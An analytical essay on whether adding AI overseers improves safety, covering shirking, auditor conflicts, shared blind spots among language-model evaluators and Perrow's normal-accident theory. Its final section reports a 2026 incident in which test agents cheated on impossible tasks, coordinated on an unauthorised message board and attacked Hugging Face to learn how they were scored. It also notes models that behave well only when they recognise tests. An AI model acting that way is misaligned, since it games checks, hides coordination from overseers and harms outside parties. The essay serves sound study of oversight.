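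EASA's failure to catch one wiring fault is harder to excuse, because it had chosen to examine how the wiring rules applied to the 737 MAX during its original review. After the crashes, it found that a failure in one bundle of wires could move the stabilizer without a command. In its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), EASA acknowledged that the original certification should have eliminated this risk. The FAA had missed the fault too. EASA may have searched less thoroughly because the FAA had already checked, or it may have made a mistake. It isn't clear from the report which.

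The flight-test staff are another possible example of shirking. They knew that MCAS had become stronger and may have assumed that someone else had told the certification engineers. This is an inference, and the investigators treated the episode as a failure of communication.

In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. It also found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the process didn't ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough. The case is therefore weak evidence of shirking, but much better evidence that several overseers can each roughly follow the rules without any of them examining the dangerous part as a whole. It also doesn't show that the FAA would have done better without Boeing's delegated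 staff, since the FAA's 24 engineers could hardly have done all the work themselves.

### When another checker makes an organization work harder

What EASA did next gives some reason to doubt that organizations loaf like individuals. It grounded the 737 MAX a day before the FAA did. It then spent more than 20 months on its own review, auditing Boeing and a supplier and having its own pilots fly test scenarios. It found the wiring fault and confirmed that one emergency procedure gave pilots too much to do. EASA didn't relax even though another regulator was also reviewing the plane, because the public had lost confidence in the first approval and EASA would be publicly accountable for the second.

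Three things could discourage AI overseers from shirking. An overseer that may have to pay damages has a reason to check for itself. An overseer that fears embarrassment will work harder if a rival might find what it missed. Staff may prepare a report more carefully if they know another expert will read it, as the first inspectors in Cymek's experiment seemed to do. These incentives are weaker if nobody can discover which overseer missed the problem, or if the overseers can all say they relied on each other in good faith.

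Politics can also discourage a second check. AIN's *Dickson* (2021) reports that two US congressmen objected when EASA planned a more independent role in approving American aircraft. They asked the US transportation secretary to confirm that the plans didn't violate the agreement between the two regulators. Steve Dickson, who led the FAA, replied that his agency was "closely monitoring" EASA's approach. An AI regulator that repeated another country's tests could face similar complaints about duplication, even if it had good reasons to distrust the original results.

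### What shirking would look like among AI overseers

Shirking would leave traces in AI overseers' reports, schedules and budgets, but each of these signs can also have an innocent explanation.

| Possible sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would point to shirking |
|---|---|---|
| A report cites another body's test instead of repeating it | The test is reliable and expensive to repeat | The overseer had access, staff and doubts about the test, but didn't check any of it |
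| Testing gets shorter once a second evaluator joins | The evaluators have divided the topics, or the tools are faster | Each topic gets less testing, and planted faults go unnoticed more often |
| A budget shrinks because another agency is active | The other agency has taken over a duty | The duty stays the same, but nobody takes on the lost work |
| Several bodies receive a warning and none follows it up | The warning was clearly false | Each body's records show that it expected another to act |

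Suppose an evaluator spent 20 days testing a model for ten dangers when it was the only evaluator, but spends 12 days after a second one arrives. If it now tests for six dangers and the second evaluator tests for the other four, each danger still gets two days and the two have divided the work. If it still claims to test for all ten, each gets only 1.2 days, and someone should check whether it is shirking.

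Published reports contain evidence both for and against shirking. In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes reported on their joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute gave the model its own set of cybersecurity challenges rather than accepting the other's result. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document that describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had examined an early version and advised against releasing it. Anthropic said that it had largely fixed the underlying problem in later versions. Its own staff also tested for deception and other misbehaviour, rather than leaving the whole job to Apollo.

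METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 comes closer to the first sign in the table, since its conclusions relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about how the model was trained. But METR said so openly, and an outside evaluator can't easily check a company's training process, so it would be a mistake to call this shirking. None of these reports shows how hard the evaluator would have worked if it had been alone, so any conclusion about shirking drawn from them is an inference.

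Some AI laws also rely on developers by design. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify what they say. This resembles the FAA's delegation to Boeing, though California doesn't let companies approve anything on the state's behalf. If state officials cite a developer's own test, we first need to establish whether they had the access and expertise to run another one. For now, a lack of either is at least as likely an explanation as shirking.

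To measure shirking directly, a government could add a second evaluator for some models before others, in random order. It could then compare how many planted faults the first evaluator caught with and without the second. Records of testing time alone wouldn't be enough, as the circuit-board experiment showed.

### Auditors whom the developer pays

The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal review. But an auditor also has a conflict of interest if the developer pays it and can replace it.

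Suppose, hypothetically, that an auditor expects to earn $5 million in profit from a developer over the coming years. Reporting a serious danger would make the developer 40 percentage points more likely to replace the auditor, so reporting it would cost the auditor $2 million in expected profit. If the auditor stays silent and the danger later becomes public, the auditor loses $20 million in damages and lost business from other clients. Staying silent is therefore more profitable if the chance of exposure is below 10%.

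A second overseer can change that calculation. If it has a 50% chance of finding and publishing the same danger, silence costs the first auditor at least $10 million on average, so the first auditor has a strong reason to look carefully and report what it finds. A second auditor hired by the same developer would add much less pressure, because it might stay silent for the same reason. An auditor that would rather not report a danger also has a reason not to look for one, and outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from shirking.

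*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Repeating an assessment of a frontier model is also harder than repeating a measurement at a chimney.

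Social ties, as well as money, could make an auditor lenient. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as its own risk staff and could publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that such an arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff find it harder to criticise them.

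Anthropic would also keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial. A government could rotate the evaluators before they became too friendly with the staff, but it would need enough people to do so, and each new team would need time to learn how the company works. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, and the experts who could fill those roles are often the ones AI companies most want to hire.

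## Finding errors that defeat every overseer at once

Two overseers can both work hard, be independent of the developer, and still miss the same danger. Engineers call this common-mode failure, but they also use the term when one part breaks and disables the others. An outside cause can make every part fail, as when volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747. A fifth engine wouldn't have helped, but it wouldn't have done any harm. An engine that explodes, however, can destroy an aircraft whose other engines are working, so every extra engine adds some danger.

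A new overseer adds little protection if it has the same blind spots as the existing ones, and it may make everyone less safe if it could leak a dangerous model.

### The cost of a shared blind spot

Suppose two overseers each miss 10% of dangers, and a fifth of those misses have a common cause that defeats both, such as a test that neither thought to run. Both then miss 2% of dangers because of the common cause. Each misses another 8% for its own reasons, and if those misses are independent, they coincide for 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, of dangers. In total, about 2.6% of dangers get past both overseers, compared with 1% if all their errors were independent.

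A third overseer with the same blind spot would lower this total only to just over 2%, and no number of such overseers could get it below 2%. A new test that caught half of the shared misses would cut the total to about 1.6% without adding an overseer.

Correlation gives a more general way to describe the overlap. It is 0 when two overseers' errors are independent and 1 when they make exactly the same errors. If they miss fractions *m*₁ and *m*₂ of dangers and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the fraction that both miss is

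*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study AI models that check the same claims. In the example above, the correlation is about 0.18. They also note that two overseers can't both miss an error more often than the better one does alone, which is why a shared blind spot can't cause a backfire by itself when each has a veto.

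### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate programmers write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all of them on a million more and compared the answers with those of a version they trusted.

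Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as we would expect if they failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared faults occurred at both universities. The student with the most experience in this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as others.

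Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Alternatively, ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the same is true of AI review, the dangers that one good reviewer misses are the ones the next reviewer is most likely to miss.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. According to Knight and Leveson's published counts, the average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while two programs picked at random failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. The multiplication rule therefore underestimated joint failures by a factor of more than 30, but two programs still failed together about 50 times less often than one program failed alone. Knight and Leveson didn't reject the method, and they warned that their result came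 from a single small problem.

N-version programming was expensive when people had to write every version. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions so cheap that people are trying it again. Its success depends partly on whether different models make different mistakes.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

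Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third for random choice. Wrong answers matched more often between more accurate models, even if different companies had built them.

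Panels of models can also all make errors on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Because their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

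People seem to be more varied than AI models. On Kohli's measure, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3.

Comparing models two at a time can hide how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong, and Chen had already corrected a fault in the grading software.

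These overlaps do the most damage under majority rule. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and could outvote any that were right. Giving each overseer a veto avoids this problem but also blocks more safe systems.

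Using a model from another company helps less than people might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, reading the models' internal signals as well as their written answers. With one way of reading the signals, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Yet both models in a pair accepted a false claim almost as often when they came from different families (8.9%) as from the same one (9.8%). With another way of reading the signals, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

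The formula helps explain why. If two overseers each miss 10% of dangers, reducing the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of dangers that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second overseer misses only 5%, that share falls to 2.9%. So a regulator might do better with a more accurate evaluator than with one chosen only for being different.

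### What AI overseers have in common

These experiments used forecasts, exam questions and other tasks with known answers. None measured how often safety evaluators miss the same dangerous ability in a model. Evaluators might differ from one another more than the models do, because they can bring in human experts and design their own tests.

Overseers can also depend on the same thing without noticing. NASA warns spacecraft designers that even backups of different designs can fail together if their power runs through a common conduit. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman gives the example of a DC-10 airliner in which an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three hydraulic lines.

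A standard set of tests could cause all AI overseers to fail at once. If five evaluators run the same tests, all five will miss a danger that the tests don't cover. A model that recognised the tests and behaved well only while taking them would also get past all five.

Another shared source of error could be an AI model that grades everyone's results. Kim and colleagues found that when a model graded other models in place of an answer key, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself. Two evaluators with separate staff and tests could still share these errors if they used the same grader. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that supervising models can inherit the biases of the models they watch, but offers no measurements.

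A regulator could measure how often overseers miss the same dangers by giving several of them the same models with known dangers planted in them. The test needs many dangers. With 100, two overseers who each miss 10% should both miss about one if their errors are independent, and two or three if a fifth of each overseer's misses have a common cause. Luck could easily produce that difference. With 500, the figures would be 5 and 13, a difference that luck is much less likely to produce. But whoever plants the dangers can include only those they have thought of, and they may have the same blind spots as the overseers.

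Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. An evaluator could likewise ask its AI graders whether a test result shows a dangerous ability and whether it shows none. But the check misses a shared error when both graders accept the false claim and reject the true one.

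Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for ways the parts could fail together and change the designs to avoid them, rather than relying on separate teams to produce different designs by chance. A regulator could similarly require one evaluator to write its own tests, or ask human experts to recheck some of the cases that an AI grader passed. But a different method may still miss the same errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal signals instead of their answers, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim less often (9.1% instead of 13.3%), but only because each model was more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as before.

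### Engines that can destroy the aircraft

In Sagan's engine example, the number of engines at which adding another does harm depends on the share of failures that are destructive. Suppose this time that each engine has a 10% chance of stopping harmlessly during a flight and another 1% chance of destroying the aircraft. An aircraft with *n* engines then survives with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.10ⁿ.

In the extract on Farnam Street, Sagan made the harsher assumption that 40% of engine failures cause all the other engines to fail. The last column applies this to the same 11% total failure rate, so each engine has a 4.4% chance of destroying the aircraft and a 6.6% chance of stopping harmlessly.

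| Engines | Survival if 1 in 11 failures is destructive | Survival if 40% are destructive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 96.0% | 83.5% |

Two engines are safest in both columns. In the first column, both engines of a twin-engined aircraft stop on only 1% of flights, so a third engine could save the aircraft on at most 1% of flights, but it also has a 1% chance of destroying the aircraft. With Sagan's figure, an aircraft with three engines is less safe than one with a single engine. The better the existing parts protect a system, the less risk a new part can add before it makes the system less safe.

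### Traitors among the guards

The same arithmetic applies to Sagan's guards. If 1% of them secretly work for the attackers, a force of five has a 4.9% chance of including at least one traitor, and a force of twenty has an 18% chance. The risk grows faster if vetting doesn't keep up, as in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation.

Sagan and Bunn, who had disagreed about guard forces in 2004, later wrote about real cases together. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes the 1984 murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. After a series of death threats, officials posted extra security staff at her home, mainly to stop an attack from outside. Two of her guards then killed her. One was her favourite and had served her for a long time, and the other was newly added. Guards were also responsible for 41% of the insider thefts in a database of such thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.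 This evidence shows that guards can be a serious danger, but it doesn't show that larger forces are less safe overall, which also depends on how many attacks the guards prevent.

Bunn had replied to Sagan that one traitor matters less among twenty guards than among five, and that a larger force can use a two-person rule. The numbers support him if traitors have no connection with one another. If 1% of guards are traitors, a force of twenty has a 1.7% chance of including two or more, which is lower than the chance that a force of five includes at least one.

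But traitors may well be connected. Indira Gandhi's two killers planned the attack together. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault, but in 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced both men to help, and took £26 million. Insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. A two-person rule should therefore stop many insiders, but it can fail when a single threat or a shared loyalty sways both people.

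### More copies of a dangerous model

Each overseer that holds a copy of a model's weights adds another place they could leak from. If each holder has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the risk of at least one leak rises from 1% when only the developer has a copy to 5.9% when five overseers also have one. Bunn's point about larger forces doesn't help, because a thief needs only one copy, however many loyal people protect the others. His two-person rule could help if each overseer required two people to approve any copying.

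A similar leak has happened outside safety oversight. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. Meta had shared them widely, so the leak is a poor guide to how often a careful evaluator would lose a copy. There is no well-known case of a regulator or safety evaluator leaking a frontier model's weights, so for now a leak through an overseer is only a reasonable fear. Researchers have, however, repeatedly measured shared errors among AI models.

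An overseer can avoid much of the risk by testing the model through an online interface, but it then can't examine the model's inner workings as freely. Evaluators who work inside the company could examine them without taking away a copy of the model, but they would grow closer to the staff they are checking. Hazardous findings are harder to contain. A report on how a model helped design a pathogen may be only a few pages long, and an overseer can hardly judge the danger without reading it.

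Shared blind spots also affect whether adding an overseer is worth the risk of giving it a copy of the model's weights. Suppose two overseers together miss 2.6% of dangerous models, as in the earlier example, and giving a third overseer the weights creates a 1% chance of a leak. If the third has the same blind spot, it will catch only another 0.6% of dangerous models, so if a leak is as bad as releasing a dangerous model, adding it does more harm than good. A third overseer that also misses 10%, but whose errors are independent of the others', would catch another 2.4% and be worth the risk.

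## Tracing the accidents that added safeguards cause

Charles Perrow was less interested in accidents that designers can foresee, such as an engine exploding and destroying the aircraft, than in those where several small faults combine in a way the designers never considered. A safeguard can contribute to this second kind of accident even when it shares no weakness with any other part of the system.

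Perrow's theory of normal accidents grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he counts four failures in that accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow thought the rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

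### Complexity and coupling

Perrow called this a system accident, or a normal accident. By "normal" he meant that the possibility is built into the system, not that such accidents are common. Far more common are what he called component failure accidents, in which a single part fails in a way that people understand and could have prevented.

In an interactively complex system, parts sit close together, share connections and do more than one job. Operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can show up in the other. On an assembly line, by contrast, a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

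Coupling describes how much slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, the process can't wait, the steps must run in a fixed order, only one method works, and the only backups are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or find a substitute that nobody planned for. Perrow placed industries and institutions on a grid, and the table shows a simplified version.

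| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are prone to system accidents. A dam is tightly coupled, so a failure can spread quickly, but engineers understand such failures. A university is complex, with many unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision.

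Tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling favours central control, because there is no time for discussion and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system, but complexity favours letting the people closest to the equipment decide, because only they can work out how several small faults are interacting. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organization to do both. The only clear solution he saw was to redesign such systems, which would make them somewhat less efficient, and he wanted society to abandon some of the most dangerous ones.

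### How safeguards add complexity

A group of *n* overseers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three overseers make 3 pairs and six make 15. Suppose each pair has a 2% chance each year of a harmful interaction, for example because one overseer deletes data the other needs. The chance of at least one such problem in a year is then 5.9% with three overseers and 26% with six.

These numbers are invented, and many real pairs of overseers have nothing to do with each other. An auditor checking paperwork in Illinois, for example, is unlikely to disrupt a British laboratory's tests. Conflicting legal duties can link overseers that never meet, but a count should include only links that could cause harm if something went wrong with what they carry, such as data, access to a model or an order to stop. Making one of the six a lead agency that handles every exchange would cut the links from 15 to 5, but every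 exchange would then depend on that agency.

Safeguards can also make faults harder to see. If one evaluator stops catching a certain danger but a second catches it every time, the combined results still look good, and nobody learns that the first evaluator's test has failed. If the second evaluator then changes its methods and misses the danger too, the danger gets through two checks that both appeared to work. Comparing the evaluators' separate findings would reveal the first failure before the second occurred.

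### The plates inside Fermi 1

Fermi 1 was a nuclear reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. The sodium entered at the bottom, where a steel cone turned the flow upward through the fuel. If the core melted, the cone would also spread out the falling fuel, which might otherwise collect and restart the nuclear reaction, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*.

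Late in construction, the builders covered the cone with six triangular plates of zirconium, which has a higher melting point than steel. Each plate was about a millimetre thick and held by three screws. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes the plates as a safety upgrade in case the flow of sodium stopped completely.

Sodium flowing past the plates eventually tore two of them loose. In June 1966, workers noticed that the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25% hotter than expected. By August it was 40 to 47% hotter. They shut down the reactor and rearranged fuel assemblies to even out the temperatures, but didn't find the cause. On October 5, as operators raised the power, two assemblies overheated and partly melted. Later calculations and experiments indicated that a plate had blocked about 97% of their coolant.

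The plant's engineers took more than two years to find both loose plates. They removed the first in March 1968. Tests the next month "reasonably confirmed" that it could have caused the melting, according to Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*. That November, after draining the sodium, the engineers found a second plate stuck beneath the core. It fell when their viewing equipment touched it. In a 1969 report in the same series, Costello judged the second plate the more likely cause because it was flatter and so could have covered more of the openings.

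Fermi 1, one of Perrow's own examples, fits half of his theory very well because a part added to limit the damage from a meltdown caused one, through an interaction its designers hadn't expected. However, it is a poor example of tight coupling because the warning signs appeared about four months before the fuel melted. Lochbaum argues that a proper investigation that summer could have prevented the accident.

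The plant later restarted, although *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the reactor as permanently disabled. Its engineers left the plates out because further analysis had shown that a complete loss of coolant flow was impossible. The plates had therefore added a risk while protecting against an accident that could not happen. It makes sense to check whether an accident is possible before adding a safeguard against it.

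### A bomber that watched a radar

The US Air Force base at Thule, Greenland, had a radar to give early warning of Soviet missiles. In 1968 a B-52 bomber also watched the radar from the air, according to The Aviationist's *On This Day in 1968 A B-52 Crashed in Greenland* (2014). If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or only the communications had failed. But the bomber was also flying what USAF Nuclear Safety (1969) calls a 24-hour airborne alert mission, with four hydrogen bombs aboard.

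On January 21, a fire started aboard the bomber after a crew member stowed foam cushions over a heating vent. The crew bailed out, and the plane crashed on the sea ice near the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) recounts that the crash scattered plutonium across miles of ice and caused a political crisis in Denmark, which had a policy against nuclear weapons.

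In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan considered the possibility of a bomb producing a nuclear explosion at the base. Headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at about the same time, much as it would in a Soviet attack. The bomber was there to help expose false alarms, but it could have caused an unusually convincing one.

No false alarm occurred, so Thule shows only that a backup can create a way for disaster to happen. An aircraft without nuclear weapons could have watched the radar. The greatest danger came from giving one aircraft two jobs, a feature Perrow associated with complexity.

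### The missile that was about to hit Tampa

Sagan's book also describes a false warning that occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the American military hurriedly set up radars to watch for launches from Cuba. Shortly before 9 a.m. on October 28, operators at the radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile would strike near Tampa, Florida, within minutes.

The Moorestown radar site was running a test tape that simulated a missile attack from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for an actual attack. The predicted impact time passed without an explosion, and staff there then explained the mistake. The radar and the test were both meant to make the country safer, but together they produced a false warning of nuclear war.

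A lack of redundancy also contributed. Other radars that should have confirmed or contradicted the report weren't operating. Moorestown also hadn't received the usual notice about the satellite, because the facility that sent such notices had other work during the crisis. The case is therefore evidence both for and against redundancy, since hastily adding a warning system created a new way to raise a false alarm, but a working second radar might have exposed the mistake within minutes.

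### Organizations with good records

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied organizations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organizations. These organizations trained constantly, learned from mistakes, gave safety a high priority and used a lot of redundancy. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them.

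They also offered an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. An organization could therefore be centralized most of the time and let people on the spot decide in an emergency.

Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal and found that Perrow's explained them better. He added that organizations fail to become highly reliable because people can't understand everything happening in an uncertain system and because groups within an organization protect their own interests. According to Perrow's summary of Sagan's findings, training was ineffective, organizations often didn't learn from accidents, and some lessons they did draw were counterproductive.

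The same record could also be evidence that the many safeguards worked. The United States went through the Cold War without an accidental nuclear explosion, though it may have been lucky. In the passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan concluded that the military had been less successful than people knew but more successful than anyone should reasonably have expected.

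### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and three co-authors thought that both sides had wrongly equated reliability with safety. Their paper, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, defines a reliable part as one that does what its specification requires, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can have one without the other. For example, NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although all of its parts worked as specified. Its legs produced a normal burst of false signals as they unfolded, and the software registered these as a landing and shut down the engines too early. A duplicate computer running the same software would also have shut them down too early.

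Redundancy helps when parts fail at random, but it can't correct a bad design. Leveson and colleagues rank it among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design or loosen its coupling. For example, if two cables have differently shaped plugs, nobody can swap them, so there is less need for a second person to check.

Dulac and colleagues also dispute that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are counterexamples to Perrow. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send an aircraft elsewhere. Both systems are loosely coupled, so their good records don't show that overlapping checks would work in a tightly coupled one. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings aren't especially safe, since their accident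 rate is high compared with many other dangerous activities.

Their criticism also applies to groups of overseers. As with the 737 MAX, a dangerous system can pass review even when each overseer follows the rules. But Leveson's remedies still require overseers, because someone has to check whether the developer has removed the hazard.

### Can anyone test the theory?

Perrow's grid is hard to test because he may have built it partly from the accidents it was supposed to explain. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he might have inferred how complex and tightly coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. He thought that avoiding this "possible circularity" would require examining new systems and collecting better data.

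Leveson and colleagues think the grid also makes wrong predictions. Airliners are in the most dangerous corner but rarely crash, while mining ranks lower and has always been dangerous. Perrow could reply that mining accidents are mostly component failures, which his theory isn't meant to predict. That is a fair answer, but someone then has to decide which accidents count as system accidents, preferably without knowing where the industry sits on the grid. Perrow himself judged that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters weren't system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

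Perrow's clearest forecast was about the year-2000 computer problem. In the updated edition of his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) considered it the quintessential normal accident of the time. Many systems did fail when the date changed, but the failures stayed isolated. He later gave some credit to extensive repairs beforehand, but also accepted that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

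Some better evidence comes from industry. According to Perrow, a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker defined complexity and coupling in measurable terms for petroleum and chemical plants, and its results supported his theory. A similar study of AI might be possible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved at major AI companies. Researchers could rate the companies' testing arrangements for complexity and coupling without knowing which had suffered incidents, then check whether the ratings matched the incident record.

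A short record without a disaster would be weak evidence about whether added safeguards help or harm. After the Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people in India in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic. None were, because conditions such as the wind or the number of people nearby were different.

### A safety test that became an attack

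Safety tests can cause accidents too. At Chernobyl in 1986, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown, according to the publisher's summary of Perrow's book. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also began with a safety test, which OpenAI was running partly to decide what safeguards its models would need.

In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research report that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed a second check would examine how they got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring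 worked.

OpenAI hadn't implemented that second check, so the agents could have passed without the attack. A published safeguard that wasn't in use had changed their behaviour, which is the sort of interaction Perrow thought designers would fail to foresee.

But the main problem in this incident was missing safeguards rather than too many, so redundancy shouldn't be blamed for it. The test was OpenAI's own, and no outside evaluator had insisted on repeating it. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it hadn't applied the protections its customers' models have, or run its monitors of the agents' reasoning on this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too generous, since OpenAI also improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident.

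Testing was not solely to blame, since agents had already begun leaving one another messages during training in May. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand its significance. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, and the agents built another within days. Better communication between the team and those leaders would have been more useful than adding a third group.

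METR's investigation can't settle how much each safeguard mattered. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their agreed scope. The best evidence on that question therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. Perrow warned that such interests often distort accident investigations. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

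Redundant oversight could make escapes more likely, because each overseer that runs its own test with reduced safeguards gives the model another chance to escape. Each extra copy of the model's weights likewise adds another chance of a leak. Overseers could reduce the number of risky runs by sharing one well-protected test site, but they would then all depend on that site's security.

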